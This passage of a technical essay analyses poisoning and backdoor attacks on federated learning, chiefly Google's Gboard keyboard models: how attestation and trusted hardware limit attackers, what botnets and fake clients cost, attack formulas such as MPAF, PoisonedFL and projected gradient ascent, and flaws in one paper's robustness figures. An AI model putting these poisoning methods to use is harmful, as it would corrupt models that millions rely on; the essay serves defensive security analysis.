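Much therefore depends on whether attackers can take part with altered software. Google can't verify a phone's owner, because it wants people to take part anonymously. Its server instead checks the phone using Android's remote attestation, which lets a device prove to a distant computer that it and its software are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices. They don't report how many devices fail the check or how many compromised devices pass it.

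They also name an attack that attestation cannot stop. A content farm could buy ordinary phones, leave the software untouched and type whatever it wants the model to learn. The phones would pass attestation because they are genuine, but the farm could poison only the data, and the software would still clip each update and observe the waiting period. These limits therefore work fairly well against data poisoning, but they fail against model poisoning if the attacker can defeat attestation. Having to defeat it makes each malicious phone harder to obtain.

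In 2024, Google's researchers still listed verifying the work done on clients among the difficulties of running federated learning. Meta's paper also describes attestation, but of the server rather than the phone. The phone checks that the server is running the published aggregation program before sending it anything, which protects the phone's owner from Meta.

### Passing the tests before release

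In simulations, researchers judge an attack by the state of the shared model, often after every round. Gboard's users never see most intermediate versions of a model. According to Bonawitz and colleagues, models don't make suggestions to users during training, and a finished model first goes through live A/B experiments, in which some users get the new model, others keep the old one, and the company compares the results.

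*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked well in even one round. That standard fits Google's system less well, because only the version that Google releases can affect users. A backdoor inserted early has to survive the remaining rounds, and attackers cannot plan to insert one late because they do not choose when they are selected.

Google also tests the training program before any phone receives it. Engineers must review the code, and the program must pass its tests in simulation, stay within limits on memory and other resources, and work on every software version it is meant to support. These checks catch faulty programs but can't detect poisoning, which clients introduce later.

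The A/B experiments by Xu and colleagues are more relevant. They measured how often people picked a suggested word, how often the prediction matched what people typed, how quickly people typed and how often they corrected a word. The reported differences were fractions of a percent. In the United States, for example, a model with differential privacy lowered the rate at which people picked suggestions by 0.39% and raised accuracy by 0.11%, compared with the network already in use. An attack that made a new model clearly worse than its predecessor would probably show up in such a test.

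Shejwalkar and colleagues pointed out that deployed systems have no unpoisoned copy of the model to compare against. The A/B test partly makes up for this, since the previous model serves as a reference, but it doesn't show how good the new model would have been without an attack. In Germany, people picked suggestions from the new neural network 8.28% more often than those from the simpler model it replaced. If an attacker had halved that gain, the new model would still have done better than the old one.

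Backdoors would be even harder to notice. If a keyboard recommends a particular restaurant after one phrase, the effect on the average typing speed of millions of people is close to zero. A test would have to include that phrase to detect the backdoor, but the tests Google has described measure general usefulness. Google hasn't published the thresholds a model must meet, so it is also unclear how small a drop in performance would block a release.

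### Training in trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory secret from the computer's operator and can prove which program it is running. Meta's system used one in 2021 to help with secure aggregation. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Zhang, Ramage and colleagues expected these environments to play a larger role in Google's keyboard. Google put them into production for analytics in 2025, and then for training Gboard models.

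In the 2026 system, each phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service running in protected hardware releases the decryption key only to those programs. After enough phones have uploaded their data, the server trains the model inside protected hardware without contacting them again. It still trains in rounds, using data from 6,500 phones in each, and it clips every contribution and adds noise. Google's engineers see only the results that the program releases.

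The change is meant to protect privacy, but it also removes several of the attacker's options. Clients no longer send updates, so they cannot forge them, which rules out model poisoning by clients. Clipping happens on the server, where a compromised phone can't skip it. The attacks in the previous section mostly rely on receiving the current shared model and building an update to suit it. Here the phone uploads its data before training begins, so an attacker has to choose the data in advance, perhaps by studying the version of the model already installed on the phone.

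The server also controls how often it uses each upload, so an attacker gains nothing by keeping a phone plugged in all day. For an English model, no phone's data appeared in more than three of 5,000 rounds, and those appearances were at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, the maximum was eight appearances, at least 561 rounds apart.

Getting data into training has become easier, however. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Under the old system, fewer than a quarter of the available phones contributed. A content farm can now be fairly sure that its data will be used, and an attacker who has broken into a phone can upload text that nobody typed.

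The design could also affect defences. A program in protected hardware can read each client's data, so it could apply trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, which ordinary secure aggregation rules out, and still reveal only the final model. Daly and colleagues don't report using either defence, and they don't analyse poisoning of the new system. The program has to be public so that outsiders can confirm that it protects privacy, which means anyone could read a defence written into it. Researchers commonly assume that attackers know the server's aggregation rule. This can look pessimistic for a company's private servers, but it would be accurate here, except for settings that the operator supplies while the program runs.

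Google has so far used this system only for models of up to ten million parameters, and its hardware is not perfectly secure. Google still A/B tests the new models before release. In one test, with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained in three weeks performed about as well as a production model that had taken two months to train.

### What software packages offer

Many organisations would start from an existing software package instead of building a system like Google's. A table by Chen and colleagues covers 14 such packages, nine from industry and five from universities. It lists no defence against poisoning for eleven of them. The other three offer Krum, Bulyan or both.

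| Purpose, as Chen and colleagues classify it | No poisoning defence listed | Poisoning defence listed |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployments | FATE, MindsporeFL, PySyft, FedLearner | IBM FL (Krum) |
| Simulation and real deployments | PaddleFL, FedML | FedScope (Bulyan, Krum and others) |
| Simulation only | TFF, FLUTE, FedScale, FedLab, PFLlib | Flower (Bulyan, Krum) |

Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of a large gap between research and industry. The table suggests that robust aggregation is uncommon, but it covers software packages, and an operator may run something quite different from what a package contains. For instance, the entry for TFF, Google's simulator, lists differential privacy and no secure aggregation, while Google has trained Gboard models with both. The table omits the systems that Google, Meta and Apple run on phones. IBM's package includes Krum, but that doesn't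 mean any of its customers has switched it on.

The classification also obscures norm bounding, the defence that operators are most likely to use. Twelve of the 14 platforms support differential privacy, which the table counts as a privacy feature. The usual method for differential privacy begins by clipping updates, which limits their norms, so many of the platforms listed as having no defence probably include norm bounding.

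### Hospitals, banks and open networks

Cross-silo systems are closer in size to the simulations. Daly and colleagues mention one project that trained on medical records from several hospitals and another in which banking partners trained a model to detect payment fraud. An attacker who controlled one participant would not have to wait to be selected, and that participant's update would be a substantial share of the total.

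The difference is who the clients are. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, banks and hospitals take part under contract, and professionals maintain their software. If an institution sends suspicious updates, the other participants can demand an explanation or exclude it. A group this small can also use technical checks that would be difficult on phones. Intel's OpenFL package, for example, can run each participant's training inside protected hardware, so the server can confirm which code produced an update before accepting it. This prevents a participant from forging updates, but a hospital with corrupted records would still pass the check.

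Attestation and contracts both restrict who can take part. A training network that accepted any volunteer would have neither, and unless its designers added some other check, an attacker could join under many names at once. Each additional client might cost little more than renting another machine. The simulations' assumption that a fifth of the clients are malicious would be much more plausible for such a network than it is for a keyboard app.

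## How many clients could an attacker control?

Most studies of untargeted attacks gave the attacker at least a fifth of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a system that runs on consumers' phones, because every malicious phone costs money and effort. They put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These limits are plausible for a keyboard app with a billion users and a server that verifies devices, but doubtful for smaller populations. They don't apply where an attacker can create fake clients.

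### The price of a malicious phone

To forge updates, an attacker needs phones whose training code they can replace. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe three ways to get them. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them, which gives full control over the system software. They could pay for access to a botnet, a network of infected devices that someone controls remotely. Or they could build a new botnet by compromising a popular app, or a component that many apps share, and using it to exploit security holes in people's phones.

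The attacker must then evade Android's malware scanner and attestation checks on the phones for as long as the attack lasts. The attacker may also have to pay skilled engineers to keep the malicious code working, because the app and its training tasks change often.

Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that anyone with these resources would spend them on poisoning. Such attackers could instead steal passwords, commit advertising or bank fraud, or hold people's files to ransom. If they wanted the keyboard to make bad suggestions, they could simply alter the app on the phones they controlled.

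That last alternative is a poor substitute, because altering the app affects only phones the attacker already controls, whereas a poisoned model affects everyone who uses it. The point about profit is stronger, but it assumes the attacker wants money. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves give the example of a company that makes a competitor's model slightly worse, and such a company has no use for stolen passwords.

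They also consider how someone might control 10% or more of the clients. They argue that an insider at the company that makes the app is a more plausible attacker than a botnet operator, but that insider could probably take over the server too. Poisoning research normally assumes an honest server, so this would be a different problem.

### From percentages to phones

The limit is higher for data poisoning, which doesn't require breaking into the phone. The table converts both limits, and the 25% assumed in some attack studies, into numbers of phones and the cost of buying them at $25 each. The last two columns use the smallest population that Xu and colleagues reported for Gboard. It consists of roughly 830,000 phones that train a model for Portuguese in Portugal.

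| Share of clients | Phones out of one billion | Cost | Phones out of 830,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250 million | $6.25 billion | 207,500 | $5.2 million |
| 0.1% | 1 million | $25 million | 830 | $20,750 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | $2.5 million | 83 | $2,075 |

An attacker almost certainly couldn't control 25% of a billion phones, but it is less clear that 0.01% is the right limit. Few criminals would spend $2.5 million on 100,000 phones to degrade a keyboard, but a government or a large company could afford it. The purchase price also doesn't explain why the limit is ten times higher for data poisoning, since a million phones would cost $25 million. A data poisoner would need a cheaper method, such as persuading people to type a phrase on phones they already own.

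Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute both limits to the 2019 survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* and to a workshop on federated learning that Google held in 2020, rather than deriving them from the cost argument. For their wider set of realistic parameters, they also cite Bonawitz and colleagues' description of Google's system. Two of Shejwalkar's three co-authors, Peter Kairouz and Daniel Ramage, worked at Google. Kairouz was also the first author of the survey, and Ramage had helped write the description of the system.

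Their position gave them operational knowledge that outsiders lack, such as how many phones fail attestation. It also gave them a stake in concluding that Google's systems are safe. The limits may still be correct, but much of the support for them comes from Google itself.

A fixed percentage is also an odd way to express a limit that depends on cost. If an attacker adds $m$ malicious clients to $H$ honest ones, the attacker's share is

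$$M = 100\,\frac{m}{H+m}.$$

With $2.5 million, the attacker can buy 100,000 phones. That is 0.01% of a billion phones, but about 0.6% of the population for Google's Brazilian Portuguese model and 11% of the population for the model used in Portugal. The phones would have to pass as Brazilian or Portuguese, and the engineers would cost as much for a small target as for a large one. Even so, the cost argument supports a limit on the number of malicious phones better than a limit on their percentage.

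### What botnets could supply

An attacker can rent or hijack infected devices instead of buying devices, and recent Android botnets have been very large. According to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), BADBOX 2.0 infected more than ten million devices, many of them televisions. Ten million devices would be 1% of a billion installations, a hundred times the proposed limit for model poisoning.

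A second botnet, Kimwolf, appeared later in 2025. *Kimwolf Exposed*, an analysis by the Chinese security firm XLab, estimated that the botnet had infected more than 1.8 million devices. XLab took over one of the addresses that infected devices contacted for instructions and counted the connections. It recorded about 2.7 million internet addresses in three days, but home connections change address, so some devices appeared more than once. XLab also missed devices that were switched off or used other control servers. It based its estimate on the busiest day, when it saw 1.83 million addresses.

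About 15% of the infected devices, roughly 260,000, were in Brazil. If they could all join the training of Google's Brazilian Portuguese model, they would make up about 1.5% of its clients.

Most of the infected devices probably couldn't pass attestation, which checks that a device is genuine and certified. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reported that two-thirds of Kimwolf's infections were on Android TV boxes with no built-in security. The BADBOX devices were also uncertified and ran the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections. Google's statement concerns advertising fraud and doesn't mention attestation, but attestation ought to reject hardware that Google never certified.

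Without attestation, TV boxes might work fairly well as malicious clients. They stay plugged in and connected to the internet, as Google and Meta require of phones. Few owners would have installed a keyboard app that takes part in training, but attackers could easily install one, since Kimwolf's operators already made money by installing apps on infected devices. Attestation is therefore the main thing keeping such devices out.

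Some malware does infect ordinary phones. McAfee's *Operation NoVoice* describes malicious apps that spread through Google Play, Android's official app store. The attackers' server examined each phone and sent back an exploit chosen for its hardware and software version. A successful exploit replaced a core part of Android, and McAfee warned that the attackers could then run their own code inside any app the user opened. An attacker needs that kind of access to forge a keyboard's updates. TechRepublic's *Android Alert* (2026) reported 50 such apps with 2.3 million downloads, but the malware targeted outdated devices, and not every download necessarily led to a break-in.

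Attestation should catch many of these phones, because their system software has changed. Preinstalled malware could be harder to catch. In February 2026 Sophos detected Keenadu, which hides in a device's firmware and copies itself into every app. If the manufacturer had approved the infected firmware, attestation could in principle accept the phone as genuine.

These botnets support the argument about profit, since their operators used them for advertising fraud, for hiding other people's internet traffic, and for flooding websites with requests until they failed. But their business also makes it easier for a poisoner to get started. According to CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, the operators of Kimwolf and three other botnets sold access to infected devices. In January 2026, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Kimwolf's operators had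 shared a screenshot indicating that they had broken into BADBOX 2.0's control panel. An attacker might therefore get a botnet without building it or paying its owner.

A botnet can also last long enough to affect a whole training run. Google's production keyboard model for English took about two months to train. XLab received its first sample of Kimwolf in October 2025, and the U.S. Justice Department took part in an operation against its control servers in March 2026. Earlier takedowns had not stopped Kimwolf for long. A researcher told KrebsOnSecurity that after one of them, it grew from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days.

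An attacker can infect far more than 0.01% of Android devices. But 0.01% could still be about right, or even too high, as an estimate of the share of Gboard clients an attacker could control. That share depends on how many infected devices run Gboard and pass attestation, which the size of a botnet doesn't show.

### Clients that don't exist

An attacker may be able to use fake clients, programs that connect to the server and imitate participants, instead of infecting real devices. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) presented fake clients as an answer to Shejwalkar and colleagues. They agreed that compromising a large share of real phones costs too much, but pointed out that free software can emulate several Android phones on one computer. The attacker fully controls these emulated phones and doesn't have to evade malware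 scanners.

Fake clients have no real users and therefore no real data from which to estimate the honest updates. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, works without such an estimate. The attacker chooses a useless model $\theta'$, for example one with random parameters, and each fake client sends

$$\Delta = \lambda(\theta' - \theta^t),$$

which points from the current shared model towards the useless one. The multiplier $\lambda$ was one million in most of the experiments. The attacker needs to know only the current model, which the server sends to every client it selects.

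*MPAF* used 1,000 genuine clients and, by default, 100 fake ones, which were enough to do serious damage even when the server used a trimmed mean. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) introduced a stronger attack, PoisonedFL, and found that from one round to the next, MPAF reversed the direction in which it pushed more than 35% of the parameters, so its effects partly cancelled out.

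PoisonedFL randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and every fake client pushes it that way in every round. The attack adjusts the size of the push according to how the shared model moved in the previous round, so that the server's defences don't filter the push out completely. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the server uses or what the honest clients send.

This attacker knows much less than the one in Fang and colleagues' study, but it controls a large number of clients. The supplement to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* specifies 1,200 genuine clients and adds 20% as many fake ones. The 240 fake clients make up 16.7% of the total.

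Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, tried to connect the two kinds of attacker. (Houmansadr also co-wrote the paper that proposed the limits.) In their hybrid attack, the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on those clients' data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like and use the optimised attacks that need this estimate.

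One paper uses a network of traffic cameras as its example. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of an infected device for $1, but that only 1% of infected devices run the target application. Getting 100 compromised clients with real data therefore means buying 10,000 devices for $10,000. Getting 100 fake clients costs only $100, because any device can be used. A hybrid of three compromised clients and 97 fake ones costs $300. In one experiment, a $500 hybrid attack did almost as much damage as a $20,000 attack that used only compromised clients.

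These prices are assumptions, and they exclude the cost of engineers and of any attempt to defeat attestation. At these prices, a botnet is not always cheaper than buying phones. If access to an infected device costs $1 and 1% of attempts succeed, each compromised client costs $100, four times as much as a $25 phone. An attacker would need ten million infected devices, about the size of BADBOX 2.0, to obtain 100,000 compromised clients. However, a newly bought phone has no user's data on it, so it resembles a fake client running on genuine hardware.

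The same proportions look very different in a large population:

| Attack | Genuine clients in the experiment | Malicious clients | Malicious clients needed with one billion genuine ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAF | 1,000 | 100 fake | 100 million |
| Hybrid attack at 10% | 999 | 1 compromised, 111 fake | About 112 million |
| PoisonedFL | 1,200 | 240 fake | 200 million |

If one computer could run 50 emulated phones, an attacker would need two million computers to reach MPAF's default proportion for a keyboard with a billion users, and about 1,700 for the model used in Portugal. Emulated clients are cheap, but controlling enough of them to attack a very large population would still be difficult.

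The server's ability to recognise a real device matters more. PoisonedFL's supplement justifies its assumption by saying that cross-device systems are open to any client. That isn't true of Google's system, which tries to exclude everything except genuine phones. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that attackers can't add large numbers of fake clients to Gboard or Siri, but warn that applications built on third-party code may be vulnerable.

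Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that deployed systems keep fake clients out. If an attacker could operate millions of fake accounts, they wrote, the company should improve its attestation before using federated learning. Their limits therefore depend on effective attestation. An app developer who has no reliable way to check devices can't assume that M will stay below 0.01%.

### An insider at one organisation

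In a consortium, a single client can give an attacker a large percentage of the total. One hospital out of ten is 10%, and one bank out of fifty is 2%. Fake clients are of little use because the members know one another, and PoisonedFL's supplement acknowledges that verified institutions are harder to imitate or break into. The more realistic attacker is someone who already works at a member institution.

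Shejwalkar and colleagues still argue that model poisoning is impractical. An outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there for many training rounds. They contrast this with ordinary data breaches, in which intruders steal information over a short period but don't change the infrastructure. Members that conspired to poison the model would break their contract, and a member that hacked another would risk criminal charges. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore expect such attacks only where someone has a strong incentive, such as a large financial gain.

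This is a good reason to doubt that a bank would deliberately sabotage a model it helped pay for. It is less convincing for a single employee who has a grudge or took a bribe, since the contract binds the bank and the employee may hope that nobody will trace the change. Secure aggregation would make that hope more realistic, because the other participants might discover that the model was faulty without being able to tell whose update was responsible.

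An attacker also doesn't always have to stay for many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered untargeted attacks, which usually require repeated participation. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, a single malicious update was enough to insert a backdoor. An employee who ran the training software would know when the last rounds were due and could time the update for then.

Outsiders can also attack a consortium through its data. A bank trains on its customers' records, so customers can supply false ones without breaking into anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues treat this as the realistic threat to consortia, and they allow each malicious customer to contribute up to 100 times as much data as an average one. In their example, there are 50 organisations and 50 malicious users. Honest users greatly outnumber the malicious ones if one malicious user joins each organisation. But if all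 50 join the same organisation, and it has room for only 50 users, they supply all of its data and effectively control one of the consortium's 50 clients, or 2%.

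## Do untargeted attacks still work in large populations?

Shejwalkar and colleagues attacked simulated populations of up to 34,000 clients, using the small percentages of malicious clients that they considered realistic. They concluded that large-scale federated learning is highly robust to untargeted attacks, even with plain averaging and no defence. Their experiments support this fairly well for data poisoning, and also show that norm bounding prevents most of the damage from model poisoning, provided that attackers can't evade it. But the evidence that plain averaging withstands model poisoning is weak, because the paper gives two different figures for its main result and its measure of damage can miss a ruined model.

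### Three simulated populations

Companies don't release the data behind their federated models, so the researchers used three public datasets: CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), and Purchase (shoppers' records to be sorted into 100 classes). They divided each dataset unevenly, so that clients held different mixtures of classes.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
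| Clients ($N$) | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Selected per round ($n$) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Average examples per honest client | About 20 | 50 | About 37 |
| Malicious clients at $M = 0.1$ | 34 | 1 | 5 |
| Malicious clients at $M = 0.01$ | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, and the researchers split each person's handwriting among ten clients, so the simulated population is less varied than 34,000 real people would be. It is still hundreds of times larger than the 50 to 100 clients in most earlier work on untargeted attacks.

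### Flipping labels

Their data poisoning attack flips labels in one of two ways. In the static version, the attacker reverses the order of the classes. In the dynamic version, the attacker first trains a substitute model on honest data from the clients it controls, then gives each example the label that the substitute considers least likely. The dynamic version works less well if the substitute has a different architecture from the shared model, which an outsider may not know.

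The attacker can also choose how much poisoned data to use. More mislabelled examples produce a larger update that does more harm, so against plain averaging the attacker wants as many as possible. To get more, it pools the data of all its clients, adds copies with random noise, and flips the labels. In the main experiments, each malicious client had 20,000 poisoned examples for FEMNIST and Purchase, and 50,000 for CIFAR-10, which is as many as all the honest CIFAR-10 clients had combined.

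The attacker must use less data against Multi-Krum, which discards most poisoned updates once the attacker uses slightly more data than an average client has. The researchers tried amounts from half to three times the average, repeated each trial ten times and reported the most damaging result.

### Projected gradient ascent

Their model poisoning attack, projected gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It has four steps:

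1. The attacker uses the honest data on its own clients to compute ordinary updates, and takes their average length, $\tau$. If the server uses norm bounding, $\tau$ is instead the server's limit, which the attacker is assumed to know.
2. Starting from the current shared model $\theta^t$, the attacker adjusts the parameters to increase the model's errors. This gives a harmful model, $\theta'$.
3. The attacker takes the difference $\theta' - \theta^t$ and rescales it to length $\tau$.
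4. The attacker tries a range of multipliers $\gamma$, privately runs the server's aggregation rule on each result, and keeps the one that moves the outcome furthest from the honest average.

The forged update is

$$\Delta' = \gamma\,\tau\,\frac{\theta'-\theta^t}{\lVert\theta'-\theta^t\rVert}.$$

Unlike the earlier optimised attacks, which derived their direction from the honest updates, this attack derives its direction from the model's errors, so it adapts to the current model and the data.

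In the last step, the attacker multiplies the update by a factor $\gamma$ that depends on the defence. Under norm bounding, the server would scale a longer update back down, so the attacker sets $\gamma = 1$. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which the server still selects every forged copy. Plain averaging doesn't check updates, so the attacker uses an enormous factor, such as $10^{20}$. At that size the choice of attack no longer matters, so the researchers reported a single result for all model poisoning attacks on plain averaging.

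### Two answers for plain averaging

The introduction to the paper gives these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, $M = 0.1$ | Model poisoning, $M = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Data poisoning lowers accuracy by two percentage points or less. Model poisoning lowers it by ten points on FEMNIST and nine on Purchase, with a tenth as many malicious clients. A system that loses this much accuracy is hard to call highly robust. Elsewhere in the paper, Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a smaller drop, from 85% to between 78% and 82%, as significant for a deployed product.

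In the results section, model poisoning lowers FEMNIST accuracy by about two points from 82.3%, and data poisoning lowers it by about five. The introduction gives losses of ten points for model poisoning and two for data poisoning, so the two passages differ on the size of both losses and on which attack is worse. Swapping the labels wouldn't reconcile them, because the data poisoning loss would then be ten points in the introduction and about five in the results.

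The starting accuracies also vary. The appendix gives 82.4% for FEMNIST and only 81.2% for Purchase. If 81.2% is correct, model poisoning lowered accuracy on Purchase by about five points instead of nine, but data poisoning raised it by four, which is unlikely.

The version that Shejwalkar and colleagues prepared for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy contains the same contradiction. Shejwalkar's doctoral dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), keeps the two-point and five-point losses but omits the passage with the 73.4% figure. The omission is slight evidence for the smaller loss from model poisoning, but he may have cut the passage for other reasons. He also reworded a caption that had described the attacks' effects at realistic percentages as "significantly low", and it now describes them as lower than previously thought.

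### A tenth of a client

With 1,000 clients, $M = 0.01$ means a tenth of a client. The paper still gives a CIFAR-10 result for that percentage, and the dissertation plots one, but neither explains how the researchers simulated a fraction of a client. Purchase has the same problem, with half a client.

They may have rounded up to one malicious client. On CIFAR-10 that would make the true percentage 0.1%, ten times the stated value, and the server would select the attacker in 2.5% of rounds. Or they may have given each selected client a 0.01% chance of being malicious. This would be a reasonable way to imitate a much larger population, and a round of 25 clients would include an attacker 0.25% of the time.

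The reported accuracy fits the random draw better. With one permanent attacker, the server would have had a 50% chance of selecting it within the first 28 of the 1,000 rounds. An update multiplied by $10^{20}$ would then have ruined a model that had barely begun to learn, yet the paper reports 82.9% accuracy, less than four points below the unattacked accuracy. This is only an inference, because the paper does not specify whether the attacker was permanent, and the result depends heavily on that detail.

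### How often a round includes an attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to rare selection. When few clients are malicious and the server picks a small fraction of them, many rounds include no attacker. The probability is easy to calculate. Each selected client is honest with probability $1 - M/100$, so all $n$ are honest with probability $(1 - M/100)^n$, and the chance of at least one attacker is

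$$1-\left(1-\frac{M}{100}\right)^n.$$

This treats the selections as independent, which is accurate enough when the population is much larger than the round. Over $T$ rounds, the exponent becomes $nT$. With $M = 0.01$, the results are as follows:

| Clients per round | Chance of an attacker in one round | Chance of an attacker within 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 71% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |
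| 1,000 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 5,000 | 39% | Almost 100% |

The experiments used rounds of 25 and 50 clients. The same paper says that rounds can include up to 5,000 clients in practice, and Google's keyboard models now use at least 6,500. At 5,000 clients, an attacker would take part in about two rounds out of five.

Without a limit on update size, a larger round doesn't dilute the attack. If the server divides a malicious update of size $10^{20}$ by 5,000 instead of 50, the result is still $2 \times 10^{16}$. When attackers are rarely selected, their attacks are less frequent but no less severe, and one successful attack may be enough. Shejwalkar and colleagues write that a single selected attacker "prevents any further learning of the global model".

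With $M = 1$, they varied the round size $n$ between 10 and 70 on FEMNIST and between 10 and 40 on CIFAR-10. This made no noticeable difference, except that larger rounds made model poisoning of plain averages more damaging. Their experiments with $M = 1$ also suggest what would happen in a large deployment, because a round of 50 with 1% malicious clients includes an attacker 39% of the time, the same as a round of 5,000 with 0.01%. They describe model poisoning of plain averages at 1% as very effective.

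### Measuring the best model instead of the last

The reported losses are only two or ten points, which seems odd if one selection ruins the model and a 500-round FEMNIST run has a 92% chance of including one. The explanation is probably how the researchers measured damage. They subtracted the model's highest accuracy in any round with the attack from its highest accuracy in any round without it.

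Suppose a model reaches 82% accuracy by round 300, and in round 301 the server selects an attacker who reduces it to random guessing. The highest accuracy is still 82%, so the measured damage is close to zero even though the final model is useless. For an attack this destructive, this measure mostly reflects how far training had progressed before the server first selected an attacker.

That moment is random, and in half of all FEMNIST runs it would come within the first 139 rounds. An early selection would produce a large measured loss and a late one almost none, so two runs of the same experiment could plausibly give losses of two and ten points. Shejwalkar and colleagues don't offer this explanation for their discrepancy, which could also be an editing mistake.

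Measuring an attack by the best model is defensible, because a company that saw its model collapse would go back to a saved copy from before the attack, and the best model is roughly what it could recover. The company would also easily notice an update of $10^{20}$. But an attacker who wanted to do lasting harm would send a smaller update that damaged the model without obviously breaking it. The experiments on plain averaging used only the enormous updates, and checking for those is already a form of defence.

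### What a limit on length changes

Norm bounding stops the attacker from making up for rare selection with a bigger update. With a limit of $\tau$, replacing one honest update with a malicious one can move the average by at most $2\tau/n$. A round contains $nM/100$ attackers on average, so the average shift per round is at most

$$\frac{2\tau}{n}\times\frac{nM}{100}=\frac{2\tau M}{100},$$

and the number of clients per round cancels out. At $M = 0.01$, this is $0.0002\tau$. With 50 clients per round, an attacker appears rarely but can move the model by up to $0.04\tau$. With 5,000, attackers appear often, but each can move it by only $0.0004\tau$. The attacks are frequent and tiny or rare and moderate, and they add up to the same amount.

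The experiments support this. At the percentages of malicious clients the researchers considered realistic, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one point under norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean. The losses mostly stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. The attacks on norm bounding became effective only at around 10%.

Small shifts could still accumulate, so the researchers also trained for 5,000 rounds with $M = 0.1$, ten times their limit for model poisoning. The selection formula gives about 125 malicious updates on CIFAR-10 and 250 on FEMNIST over that many rounds. Together, these could have moved the model by up to $10\tau$ if they all pointed the same way and nothing corrected them. Accuracy fell by less than five points with norm bounding and did not fall with Multi-Krum or trimmed mean.

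The researchers call norm bounding equivalent to the more sophisticated rules, and the main experiments support this. The longer test suggests a small difference in a long training run, and some of Google's models train for more than 3,000 rounds. However, the loss is at most five points, and the attacker had ten times as many clients as the researchers thought possible. The dissertation's plots also show that the researchers' new attack was not the strongest against norm bounding in this test, since the attack by Fang and colleagues did more damage on CIFAR-10 and the 2021 attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr did more on FEMNIST.

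These results assume that the server applies the limit to every update. In Google's phone-based system, the phone clips its own update, so an attacker who has replaced the software may be able to skip this step, in effect leaving the server with a plain average. The favourable results for norm bounding therefore apply to data poisoners, who leave the software intact, and to systems in which the server checks each update's length, either directly or through a cryptographic proof.

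### Why the other two rules held up

When $M$ is small, a round that includes any malicious clients usually includes only one. Many of the methods that defeated Multi-Krum and trimmed mean in smaller simulations need several in the same round. A lone malicious client can't lower its Krum score by having others send the same update, but it can still use data from the attacker's other clients to estimate the honest updates. If the server drops the highest and lowest value of each parameter, one malicious client can't move the trimmed mean outside the range of the honest values.

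In the simulation, both rules also used the true number of malicious clients in each round, which a real server's operator would have to guess. When that number is zero, a trimmed mean drops nothing and becomes a plain average, which may be why both reached 86.6% on CIFAR-10 without an attack. With a fixed guess, the server would discard some honest values in every round.

The ranking of the aggregation rules changed when 10% of clients were malicious. The attacks damaged trimmed mean more than norm bounding on FEMNIST and about equally on CIFAR-10, even though trimmed mean and Multi-Krum can in theory tolerate up to 25% malicious clients. The researchers concluded that rules with theoretical guarantees still need to be tested against strong attacks.

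Some aggregation rules reduced accuracy more than the attacks they were meant to stop. With no attacker present, Krum reached 46.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, but it compares every pair of updates, so a round of 5,000 updates would require about 12.5 million comparisons. Norm bounding measures each update once and did not reduce accuracy in this test.

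Shejwalkar later examined whether clients could repair a poisoned model by training it further on their own data. This personalisation helped the average client in ordinary use, but it didn't repair the damage from untargeted attacks when many clients were malicious.

### Limiting how much data a client can use

The main experiments gave data poisoners up to 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client. Shejwalkar and colleagues considered 100 times a realistic maximum, because a phone can process only so much in the time allowed. They tested amounts from 1 to 10,000 times the honest average. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, they report negligible damage at up to 1,000 times the average when no more than 1% of clients were malicious, even with plain averaging. As a simple defence, they recommend limiting how much data each client may use.

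That report conflicts with the five-point loss in their results section, where the FEMNIST attackers made up only 0.1% of clients and each had 20,000 examples, 1,000 times the average of 20. The report is easier to reconcile with the two-point loss in their introduction.

A limit on the number of training examples works well against data poisoners because they run the genuine software, which can stop reading once it reaches the limit. Model poisoners can ignore the limit, but they don't need data in the first place.

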